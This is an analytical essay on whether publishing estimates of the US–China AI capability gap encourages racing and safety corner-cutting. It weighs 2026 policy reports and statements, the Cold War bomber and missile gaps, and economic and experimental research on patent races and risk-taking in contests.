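# Whether publishing measurements of national AI gaps intensifies racing

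## What a national AI gap is and what counts as racing

A national AI gap is the distance between the best AI systems of one country and the best of another, usually the United States and China. It is usually given as the number of months since American models were as good as the best Chinese models are today. Governments, universities, research groups and financial analysts publish such estimates. On 1 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce, reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, trailed the American frontier by about eight months. Does publishing a report like that make anyone at an AI company or in a government less careful about safety?

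CAISI arrived at its eight-month figure by scoring AI models on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. V4 Pro's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro level with American systems that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is probably better because it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, though a different mix of subjects might have produced a different number of months.

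A published gap is an estimate that anyone can read, and one model can have two of them. The capability gap is how far the leader's AI actually exceeds the next rival's, which nobody observes directly. The perceived gap is what decision-makers believe the gap to be and act on, and it may match neither the capability gap nor any published one. The leader is whoever is currently ahead, and the laggard is whoever is behind. Both words can apply to firms or states, and an American company can lead every Chinese developer while trailing another American company.

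### From a published number to a safety decision

Publishing a measurement affects safety only if three things follow in order. First, the measurement must change decision-makers' perceived gap. Second, the new perceived gap must change what they think they would gain by moving faster. Third, they must choose a different safety level, meaning a different probability that the technology works without a disaster. These decision-makers may be company executives deciding how long to test a model, or officials deciding what tests to require.

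It is unclear how much published estimates of a gap shape what decision-makers believe about it. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored near the American frontier on several public rankings. Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), wrote that until then American AI leaders and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates of a lag of six to twelve months, and cited CAISI's estimate of eight months as an example. If that is right, published gaps had shaped perceived ones. But this is a reporter's description of a mood, and Axios named nobody who had held the belief. Decision-makers can also choose among estimates that disagree. In October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models just 3% behind on one benchmark, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. By late November,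 Tom's Hardware suggested a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Officials may also have secret estimates that they trust more than the public ones. For example, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attached a classified annex to the public report on Chinese models that it wrote with the House's select committee on China.

Whether a change in the perceived gap makes speed look more valuable depends on what the winner gets and for how long. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so quickly that a lead brings little advantage. Their main example is o1, the first of OpenAI's models to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods, but the release showed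 competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. If leads are that short-lived, learning that a rival is three months behind instead of eight should change very little. The argument is weakest if AI can improve itself, because a small lead might then compound. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, arguing that returns to research usually diminish and that hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck. Someone who thinks they are wrong has a much stronger reason to care about a lead of a few months.

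The gain from speed also depends on enmity, which is how much a competitor loses if the rival wins *safely*. At zero enmity, a competitor doesn't mind who builds the technology as long as it is safe. At maximum enmity, a safe victory for the rival is as bad as a catastrophe, so almost any risk looks acceptable if it improves the odds of winning. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI, a view close to maximum enmity.

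One reason that wanting speed might not lead to lower safety is that safety work may not slow development much. The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects the assumption that removing rules would speed up development considerably, which he calls "low drag", and claims that well-designed rules often help innovation. Much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental regulation, as he acknowledges, so it is suggestive at best for AI.

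Another reason is that people may choose a policy first and then cite a gap to support it. David Sacks, an investor, was until recently President Trump's chief adviser on AI. During the 2025 fight over a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, he put China perhaps three to six months behind, according to CIO Dive, and warned against overregulation. In June 2026, as Fox Business reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he put the American lead at six to nine months, added that "every month counts", and warned against a regulator that would approve AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. His estimate of the gap had grown by about three months, but his conclusion about rules had not changed. One man's rhetoric doesn't prove that numbers never matter, but it fits Arbel and Tokson's suspicion that the race can serve as a convenient excuse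 for labs that want to spend less on safety anyway.

Other people have started from a narrow gap and reached the opposite conclusion. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August 2026 that Chinese models were potentially only three to six months behind, and treated this as a reason for CAISI to test more (Khanna 2026). Abiri cites a gap in benchmark scores that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that nobody should give up lasting safety for an advantage that vanishes so quickly. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the AI critic Gary Marcus said that he did not doubt a CAISI report on China's progress but objected to the case for minimal regulation that Sacks had drawn from it. People who see the same gap can evidently hold quite different views about rules, so knowing someone's perceived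 gap is not enough to predict their safety level.

### Racing and cutting corners

Racing means speeding up or spending more because of a rival. Cutting safety corners means accepting a higher chance of harm to move faster, for example by testing less, weakening safeguards or releasing a model earlier. If an American lab responds to a Chinese release by buying twice as many chips, but runs the same tests on its next model as on its last, it has raced without cutting corners. A lab can also cut corners with no foreign rival in mind, for example by skipping a test to meet a launch date.

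Racing probably makes companies more tempted to cut corners on testing, which takes time and staff they could use elsewhere. But a rise in spending after a gap is published doesn't show that they did, so anyone who claims that publication makes AI more dangerous needs separate evidence of corner-cutting. Racing and corner-cutting are easy to confuse because companies announce their data centers and release dates but rarely disclose the tests they skip.

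Governments give mixed signals about whether they are racing. Four days after CAISI published its eight-month figure, Axios reported new agreements for the US government to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Nothing suggests that the figure caused the agreements. The administration was adding safety checks while still wanting faster AI development. In September, the Associated Press described the United States and China as continuing to race while both voiced concern about the risks (*As the world debates the risks of AI*, ABC News, 2026).

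Some statements bear directly on safety. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, who ordered the military to integrate AI into a range of its systems and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it, so this is a state explicitly accepting more risk for more speed. After Kimi K3 took first place in a public ranking for one kind of programming, Sacks used the result to argue against having federal agencies approve models before release, as Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Within days he was also blaming American companies' guardrails for making the country less competitive, according to Fortune (2026), though his complaint about "woke" models suggests that he had political content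 in mind at least as much as dangerous capabilities. The published ranking supplied an argument for looser rules, but neither article offers evidence that any developer then tested less.

Evidence about Chinese developers can be misread in a similar way. Khanna quoted a joint British and American evaluation which found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. That is evidence of a low safety level, but it would be evidence of cutting corners only if Moonshot had accepted the weakness in order to move faster, and the evaluators did not investigate Moonshot's reasons.

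### What people believe when nobody publishes

It is tempting to compare a world with published gaps to a world in which nobody knows anything. The realistic alternative looks different, and the United States came near to trying it in 2026. Gizmodo, in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House to object. His letter, which his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), also describes an executive order of 2 June that sets up a *classified* process for measuring the cyber capability of advanced models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.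 Under such an arrangement the government goes on measuring and everyone else goes on guessing. (The pause was incomplete in any case. CAISI (2026) put out an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, that contains figures from as late as 17 July.)

In theories of AI races, competitors with private information know only their own capabilities, while competitors with public information know everyone's. Real competitors fall between these extremes. Chinese developers release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run, so an American lab can test those models without waiting for CAISI. Mostly, only the systems that a company has not yet released stay private. People judging those systems, and officials who cannot run their own tests, rely on what others claim. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, contrasts a measured lag of about six and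 a half months with the claim by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that China is "nanoseconds behind", and points out that Huang wants permission to sell China more chips. Beliefs about a rival were similarly inflated in the late 1950s, when many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that did not exist.

The argument against publishing is that when both sides know they are close, each has a reason to cut corners. A leader who learns that its rival is three months behind can see that a two-month safety test would use up most of its lead, and the rival can see that skipping the same test might put it in front. If neither had known the gap, each might have taken its time. Harm that comes from true information becoming known is usually called an information hazard, and the claim that knowing rivals' capabilities can raise risk goes back at least to a 2013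 formal model.

The case for publishing is that competitors who can't see each other's progress plan for the worst. An official relying only on DeepSeek's own results would have thought that the United States led by two months, and CAISI's report gave reason to think the lead was eight. Days after Kimi K3's arrival alarmed Washington, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks. That finding could also have reassured someone who feared that China had already caught up, at least a little, and they might then have seen less need to cut testing to save time.

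This calming effect depends on how people were wrong beforehand, because an accurate measurement frightens those who had been too relaxed. In its November report, the House Homeland Security Committee said the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas such as cybersecurity.

### Narrow gaps and wide gaps

Intuitions also conflict about which size of gap is more dangerous, and they differ for the leader and the laggard. For a leader, the common view, as in Sacks's "every month counts", is that a narrow gap is worse because each month of testing uses up a larger share of the lead. A wide gap would then give the leader room to be careful. Sacks has described as a fallacy the old belief that America was so far ahead that "we could pretty much do whatever we wanted", and the rules he objects to are one thing a country might do with such a lead.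 A leader with time to spare may test more, but it may also conclude that nobody can catch it and stop worrying about its own products. A country that expects a decisive prize may want to extend a wide lead while it lasts.

When the gap is narrow, the laggard is tempted to take risks, because saving a little time might be enough to overtake the leader. When the gap is wide, the laggard may give up on first place and be careful, since it has nothing to gain from risks, or it may decide that careful work guarantees defeat and that its only chance is to gamble. Much depends on decisiveness, which is how reliably the better performer wins rather than luck deciding the outcome. If the better performer nearly always wins, a small advance can settle a close contest but does almost nothing for a competitor far behind. If luck plays a large part, the laggard has some hope at any distance, and the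 exact size of the gap matters less to both competitors.

A state that falls behind in AI can also attack its rival, an option a company lacks. Arbel and Tokson warn that a country which believes its rival is about to build a weapon capable of neutralizing its defenses might decide that a preemptive strike, perhaps a nuclear one, offers better odds than waiting. This could happen even if neither side skipped any safety tests, and it would depend on how wide the threatened government *believed* the gap to be.

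## The bomber and missile gaps, 1955–1962

Twice in the 1950s, American officials believed that the Soviet Union was building many more long-range weapons than it was. Better intelligence showed both times that they were wrong, but the United States kept building. These episodes are the ones most often cited as evidence that accurate measurement calms a race, so the reasons the buildup continued bear on whether publishing the true size of an AI gap would make people less hasty.

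### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés at a Soviet air show counted 28 Bison bombers, a new type that could perhaps reach the United States. Fred Kaplan describes what followed in a chapter of *The Wizards of Armageddon*, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and declassified documents. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many Bisons as they had flown. They estimated the Moscow factory's capacity from its floor space, assuming two shifts, and added a second factory that they expected the Soviets to build. In 1956 the government's intelligence agencies jointly judged in their National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to attack the United States within four or five years. American targeting studies had also suggested that the Soviets would need about 500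 bombers to destroy all their presumed targets, which made the number easy to believe.

CIA economists found the mistake by reading the numbers painted on the planes' tails. The attachés' photographs showed numbers ending in 20 to 24 and in 30 to 34, but never in 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making Bisons in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten, so production was about half of what the official estimate implied. Kaplan credits the tail numbers with ending the bomber gap more than the U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956 and often get the credit. In September 1961, McNamara still counted only about 150 Soviet heavy bombers, some of them tankers, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. The United States then had 555 B-52s.

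There is little sign that the correction saved money. The United States spent $1.6 billion on SAGE, a warning and control network for shooting down bombers, and finished it years after the CIA's economists had halved their estimate of the threat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Gaps in Our Aerospace Defense*. But the Air Force had accepted the idea of SAGE in 1953, two years before the air show, so the exaggerated count can't have started the program either. The official bomber estimate also stayed high until late 1957, when the agencies became equally worried for a different reason.

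### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to another continent and could not be stopped by any defense. On 4 October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. The United States planned to have 65 of its own Atlas missiles by 1961. According to Kaplan, no solid evidence supported the figure of 500, which Air Force Intelligence had reused from the bomber estimate.

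Alarm about the secret estimate became public. The Gaither report, a secret study of American defenses by outside experts for President Eisenhower, reached the press that December under a headline about "grave peril". The University of Oregon's *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* connects the leak to the later charges of a missile gap. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy (1958) warned that the most critical years would be 1960 to 1964. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the alarm. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes his boast that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In February 1959 he announced that mass production was under way.

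The Soviets deployed very few missiles. This table compares three American estimates with the number of launchers that later analysis found. The figures come from Bird and Bird and from the State Department's Office of the Historian, in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961).

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Estimate of February 1960 | Estimate of June 1961 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual number |
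|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 50–100 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 100–200 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

The agencies' estimates differed in ways that suited their budgets. In 1960 the Air Force, which wanted a large missile force, expected the Soviets to have 700 ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected 200 and came closest. Many of the people arguing in public had seen only the highest estimates. Kaplan writes that the leading Democratic critics in the Senate heard the Air Force's figures and knew nothing of the dispute. They suspected the CIA of hiding Soviet tests, partly because of a former Air Force officer who worked for the manufacturer of the Atlas missile. Researchers at RAND, a think tank under contract to the Air Force, thought they were being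 cautious when they checked their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, but they didn't know that some agencies predicted only 50.

Better evidence arrived in August 1960, when a Corona satellite returned its first film. That one flight photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 missions together. But to prove that missiles were absent, analysts needed photographs of nearly everywhere missiles might be, and that took another year. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev cared more about appearing to have a large force than about having one. On 6 September an intelligence memorandum, since published by the Office of the Historian, called the June figure of 50 to 100 launchers "probably too high". The new estimate of 21 September cut it to between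 10 and 25. It attributed the low number to a Soviet decision to wait for a smaller ICBM because the first was too cumbersome to deploy widely. The Air Force still dissented, estimating about 50.

Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap for years. When the charges began to circulate in 1958, he asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and learned how many false assumptions had gone into it. Kaplan says this made him confident enough to resist the new alarm. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reported that officials in his administration argued that American destructive power could stay on a "plateau". Eisenhower's response is probably the best evidence in the episode that measurement has a calming effect. But he could not share what he knew, because revealing that spy planes had found few missiles would have revealed what the planes could do. The National Park Service's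 *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* explains that Richard Nixon kept quiet during the 1960 election for the same reason. Congress, the press and most voters therefore remained as frightened as before.

Collecting the information also provoked the Soviets. Eisenhower stopped U-2 flights for sixteen months, partly because the Soviets complained about them and partly because he hoped for arms control. He resumed them under pressure to settle whether there was a missile gap, and on 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2.

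### Why the United States kept building

In mid-1961 the United States had about 40 ICBMs to the Soviet Union's 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. A later intelligence estimate, published by the Office of the Historian, projected 250 to 350 Soviet launchers by mid-1965. It is hard to see in these numbers that learning a rival is far behind makes a country slow its buildup.

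Most of the missiles, however, came from decisions made before September 1961. McNamara sent Kennedy his plan two days after the new estimate. It provided for 999 ICBMs by mid-1965, only 150 of them new purchases. The government had already ordered the other 849, which were older Atlas and Titan missiles and 600 Minutemen, a newer and cheaper type. On this view, the corrected estimate came too late to affect most of the buildup.

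I don't think that explanation is enough, because governments can cancel planned weapons. The transcript *Missile Hearings 16 MAY 1961* (1961) records that in March 1961 Kennedy dropped two planned Titan squadrons and postponed a rail-based version of the Minuteman. In the same message he added 150 Minutemen in underground sites. He also sped up the building of Polaris missile submarines for the second time in two months (Shapley, *promise and power*, 2013). Yet Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March he and McNamara had concluded that the gap was in America's favor. Senior officials thus went on adding missiles when they no longer believed the Soviets were ahead. They may have been hedging, since the official estimate had not yet changed and McNamara had not ruled out that the Soviets would move ahead over the next three years.

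Domestic politics gave the Kennedy administration a reason to build a larger missile force. When McNamara told reporters early in 1961 that the Soviets probably had no more ICBMs than the United States, the uproar reached the White House, according to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that he did not know the truth about it until he took office. If that is right, it is harder to blame his position on bad intelligence. The 1961 *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* set out the views of several advisers who had reviewed McNamara's plan. Most of them thought it exceeded what the country needed on purely military grounds, particularly given the newer intelligence. They also warned that even McNamara's numbers might look small to a public that expected missile forces to keep growing.

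McNamara also had a military argument, which depended little on how many missiles the Soviets had. He wanted enough weapons to survive a Soviet attack, hit Soviet bases and still threaten Soviet cities, and he hoped for "substantial military superiority" even after being attacked. He pointed out that if the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast came true, the two countries would be equal in mid-1964, at about 850 ICBMs each. When he made this argument, the government's best evidence already made that forecast look very unlikely. But an official who plans for the worst case and also wants a lead won't cut much when the most likely estimate of enemy forces falls.

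The United States might have built even more missiles without the correction. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569 ICBMs and Polaris missiles by 1967, and McNamara proposed 1,887, saving about $10 billion over five years. But McNamara had circulated a draft containing cuts on 29 August, three weeks before the new estimate, and LeMay (1961) was already objecting to them in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*. The correction probably helped McNamara defend a limit he had chosen on other grounds. He also planned to reduce yearly spending on strategic forces from $9.3 billion to $4.1 billion by 1967. This is less of a retreat than it looks, since a missile costs most in the year the government buys it and remains in place for years.

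### Gilpatric's speech and Cuba

The columnist Joseph Alsop leaked the main finding of the September estimate within four days, and the government then disclosed the gap officially. On 21 October, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric told the Business Council, a group of company executives, that the United States could suffer a surprise attack and still strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets had used (*Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense*, 1961). Time's *Our Real Strength* reported that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text. Gilpatric later said that one purpose was to influence the Soviet Union over Berlin, where it was challenging Western access (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, 1986). The Soviet defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, replied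 at the Communist Party congress then meeting in Moscow, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site.

The missile gap that the Americans published was wide and in their favor. Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, but he now learned that the Americans knew too and were willing to tell everyone, including his allies and his generals, so he could no longer bluff. In 1962, the year after the gap was published, he sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, from where they could reach much of the United States.

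Historians disagree about whether the speech helped cause Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba. If it did, the likely reason is that the public humiliation pressured him to repair the nuclear balance quickly, and missiles in Cuba were a cheap way to do it. The main alternative explanation is that he wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

The evidence that Gilpatric's speech helped cause the Cuban deployment is mostly timing and a plausible motive. The United States also kept adding missiles after the speech, so Khrushchev would have had a reason to act without it. In March 1963, American analysts judged that the Soviets were "far from willing" to accept inferiority and would try to offset it by means other than matching American numbers (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22*, 1963). That fits the argument that the missile balance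 itself gave Khrushchev a reason to act, but it is an outsider's reading of Soviet motives after the crisis. Gilpatric himself, in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, called the missiles an important tactical step that would have complicated Berlin and NATO, but denied that they were a major strategic move. The speech may have contributed, but nobody seems to have shown that it was decisive. Even so, the case counts against the assumption that a wide published gap makes the country behind give up.

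### Sputnik as a public demonstration

Anyone could confirm that Sputnik was in orbit, whereas the intelligence estimates were secret and rival agencies could dissent from them. The American reaction was correspondingly fast. Eisenhower began to treat the country's own satellite program as urgent, which he had not done before. One launch failed in December 1957 and another succeeded in January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. Bird and Bird list other responses to the Soviet satellites and missile test, including new science education programs, financial help for students, and money for about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once.

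Emery-Xu and colleagues classify the space race as having public information and a small gap, and the ICBM race as having private information and a large gap. But the two races were closely connected. Sputnik showed that the Soviets had a powerful rocket, and many Americans inferred that they would soon have hundreds of missiles. That inference was wrong because the rocket, though good for launching satellites, was a poor weapon. Its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and it needed an enormous amount of ground equipment. It took four years of secret work to correct the mistake. A model's accurate score on a public benchmark could similarly mislead people about a country's other AI abilities.

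### Numbers and safety

Almost all of this evidence is about how many weapons each side built and how much it spent. It shows that the two sides raced and, at most, that accurate information did little to slow them. It doesn't show that anyone accepted a less safe missile or skipped a test because of an estimate. The Cuban missile crisis was extremely dangerous, but the danger was a deliberate or mistaken war, not a technology failing because its makers hurried.

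Air Force commanders began programs to keep some bombers in the air at all times, partly because they feared a surprise missile attack. Constantly flying nuclear weapons must raise the chance of an accident, so belief in the gap seems to have made nuclear weapons less safe. Kaplan adds that the Air Force also liked the policy because it wore out planes that the service wanted to replace and improved pilots' morale.

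The other episode is the explosion of a new Soviet ICBM at its test range on 24 October 1960, which killed or injured hundreds of people. The dead included Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces. CIA analysts attributed the explosion to a malfunction. It would be an example of a laggard cutting corners on safety only if the missile's makers had taken risks to save time, and the CIA's history of the episode offers no evidence that they did. Even if they did, the explosion happened a year before Gilpatric publicized the gap in his speech, so the speech cannot have been the reason.

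## Research on contests with visible standings, from 1983

The missile gap is hard to learn from because so much happened at once, including an election, a crisis over Berlin and a budget fight between armed services. Economists have studied simpler contests, in which a few competitors pursue a known prize and can all see who is ahead. Their research separates effort, which is how much a competitor spends on trying to win, from risk-taking, which is choosing a method with very uncertain results over a dependable one. Seeing a wide gap can make a laggard spend less and take more risks, so a fall in its spending would not show that it had become more careful.

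### Effort in a patent race

In a patent race, firms try to invent the same thing and the first to succeed gets the patent. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) analyzes a race between two firms that need a fixed number of steps to finish. In each period a firm can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. Each firm knows how far its rival had got by the end of the last period, but not what the rival is doing now. If both finish in the same period, the patent goes to the firm that has gone further, and if they are tied each has an even chance.

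Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 20. If the firms are level with two steps left, each takes both at once, since a firm that took only one would let its rival win. Each pays 20 for an even chance of 100, so its position is worth 30. If one firm is then moved a step ahead at no cost, it can pay 20 for two more steps and finish further along than its rival could. It is sure to win, so its position is worth 80. The extra step is therefore worth 50, half the value of the patent.

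A firm that has three steps left when its rival has one cannot finish before the rival does, so its position is worth nothing. If it were given a free step, it would have two left and could tie by sprinting, provided the rival took only one step. But the rival knows this, and with these numbers it takes two steps 60% of the time, which leaves the laggard a 40% chance of a tie worth 50. The expected gain of 20 equals the cost of the sprint, so the free step is worth nothing to the laggard. A firm that is two steps behind therefore drops out, and the leader slows to one step at a time, which costs less.

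Firms in this model race hardest when they are level. A more valuable patent makes them keep up that pace for longer and makes a firm one step behind more likely to chase, but it does not bring a firm two steps behind back into the race. If AI works the same way, claims that the winner will dominate the world are most likely to speed up rivals who already believe they are close.

Fudenberg and colleagues also worked out what happens when firms can see each other's progress sooner. A period in their model is the time a firm can work unobserved. If that time is halved, a laggard competes only when it is within half a step of the leader. As this time approaches zero, any lead makes the laggard quit, because the leader can respond to a sprint before it succeeds. Better visibility therefore reduces racing in this model, unless the firms are exactly level. This argument for publishing differs from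 the claim that measurements correct exaggerated fears, because here the laggard quits when it can no longer surprise the leader. Published AI gaps may not have this effect, because they mostly describe models that companies have already released, while a surprise would come from an unreleased one.

A laggard also has a reason to stay in the race if a lucky breakthrough could put it in front. In another version of the model, the invention has two stages, and who completes the first depends on chance. A firm with less experience may keep going because it could complete that stage first and drive its rival out. If it has no hope of becoming the favorite, it may quit even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. How much a wide AI gap discourages a laggard should therefore depend on whether the laggard expects AI to advance by steady accumulation or by breakthroughs that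 could come from anyone.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modelled a race in which progress is uncertain and firms keep responding to each other. In their main model, the leader makes more effort than the laggard, and effort rises as the gap narrows. In a later continuous-time version, *Racing Under Uncertainty*, laggards are again discouraged in some cases. These are theoretical results about firms that calculate perfectly, and people who fall behind give up less readily than the models predict.

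### Laggards in the laboratory

In an early test, *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), people played a patent race based on Harris and Vickers's model, and the results gave little support to the theory. Leaders did not invest more than laggards who were only moderately behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Players who were level invested more near the end, but players in general invested more as they progressed, so being level may have had little to do with it.

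Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, got results closer to the predictions. They had 94 people play 470 two-player races based on the 1983 model. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2 units of money or two for 0.8, and the first to collect 16 points won 20 units. Before choosing, each player saw the other's points, costs and past choices. If both bought points in a round, each gained a bonus point, which represented firms learning from each other's research.

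In theory, two players who both start from zero should go at full speed to the end and earn 5.2 units each. If one starts with a two-point lead, the other should quit immediately and earn nothing, while the leader proceeds slowly to the finish and earns 17.2 units. That is more than the 10.4 units that two even players would earn together, because neither player wastes money on hurrying.

The real players did work hardest when tied. On a scale from 0 to 2, their average effort in the longer races was 1.65 when tied, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Laggards still invested well above zero on average. The bonus point may have encouraged them to keep investing, since a player who bought nothing could not receive it. Their effort fell with experience, from 0.97 in the first half to 0.59 in the second in sessions that began with short races,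 and from 1.10 to 0.95 in the other sessions.

Sport and other experiments provide similar evidence. Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, cite Brown's (2011) finding that competitors perform worse when they face a superstar who is very likely to win. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018) in which stronger competition led firms that were level to invest more and laggards to invest less. The evidence that rivals try hardest when they are close is fairly good, but tests have mostly not supported the prediction that a distant laggard stops trying altogether.

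### Why a laggard gambles

Effort is only half of the story, because a competitor can also change how risky its methods are. Suppose that two competitors have one round left, and that each one's result in it follows a bell curve. If the leader is ahead by Δ points, and the spreads (standard deviations) of the leader's and the laggard's results are σ₁ and σ₂, the laggard's chance of winning is

Φ(−Δ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

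where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A cautious method has a spread of 5 and a gamble has a spread of 20, with the same average result. The table gives the laggard's chance of winning while the leader stays cautious. "Works harder" means that the laggard adds two points to its average result and stays cautious too.

| Points behind | Changes nothing | Works harder | Gambles |
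|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 61% | 50% |
| 10 | 8% | 13% | 31% |
| 40 | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% | 3% |

Extra work helps most when the two competitors are level, and the gamble is then useless. A competitor ten points behind gains far more from the gamble than from extra work, so it could reasonably cut its spending and take a bigger risk at the same time. A competitor forty points behind gains little even from the gamble, so it might not take it if failure carried any penalty.

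The leader has the opposite incentive. If it also gambled when ten points ahead, the laggard's chance would rise from 31% to 36%, so the leader does better by staying cautious. But this assumes that the two gambles are independent. If both competitors make the same bet and it succeeds or fails for both, the leader stays ten points ahead, so it can protect itself by copying the laggard. Nishihata and Otani credit Nieken and Sliwka (2010) with showing that the correlation between risks affects how both sides behave. This matters for AI because companies use similar methods. If two developers would save the same two months by skipping the same test, a leader who sees its rival skip it can keep its lead by skipping it too.

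### Weightlifters

Outsiders usually see only a competitor's result, so they cannot easily tell how much risk the competitor meant to take. Weightlifters, however, announce the weight before they try to lift it. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used these announcements to test whether competitors who are behind take more risk, an idea that they say Cabral (2003) and Anderson and Cabral (2007), among others, had formalized. They studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006.

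Each athlete makes six attempts, three at each of two kinds of lift, and only the heaviest successful lift of each kind counts. A board shows everyone's attempts and results. Announcing a heavier weight is riskier, since the athlete gains more by succeeding but is more likely to fail. On average, 32% of final attempts succeeded. Genakos and Pagliero compared the same athlete at different ranks within the same competition, so that their results would not simply reflect stronger athletes ranking higher and lifting more.

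Athletes announced heavier weights as their rank fell from first to sixth, and progressively lighter ones further down. Below seventeenth place, they took about as much risk as the leader. The difference between first and sixth was at least 1.8 kilograms, about half the usual increase between attempts. This estimate corrects for the effect of earlier attempts on both an athlete's rank and their next choice. A simpler comparison gave 0.9 kilograms. The largest differences between neighboring ranks were between first and second and between third and fourth. That fits the theory well, because a leader has no place to gain and an athlete in fourth is one place short of a medal.

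Leaders also performed worse. At a given weight, an athlete was at least 10% more likely to succeed when ranked sixth than when ranked first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to pressure. They conclude that disclosing rankings hinders leaders and makes those just behind them take more risk. But every athlete in their data could see the rankings, so Genakos and Pagliero could not compare visible rankings with hidden ones.

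Nishihata and Otani come a little closer to that comparison in a study of bench press competitions, which they updated in March 2026. They used about 267,000 competition entries to study pressure from the rivals ranked immediately above and below each lifter. The rules helped, because a lifter has about a minute to declare the next weight and must often do so before knowing how the next rival's attempt went. Pressure from either side led lifters to attempt heavier weights. Those defending their place were slightly more likely to succeed, while those trying to overtake a rival were less likely to.

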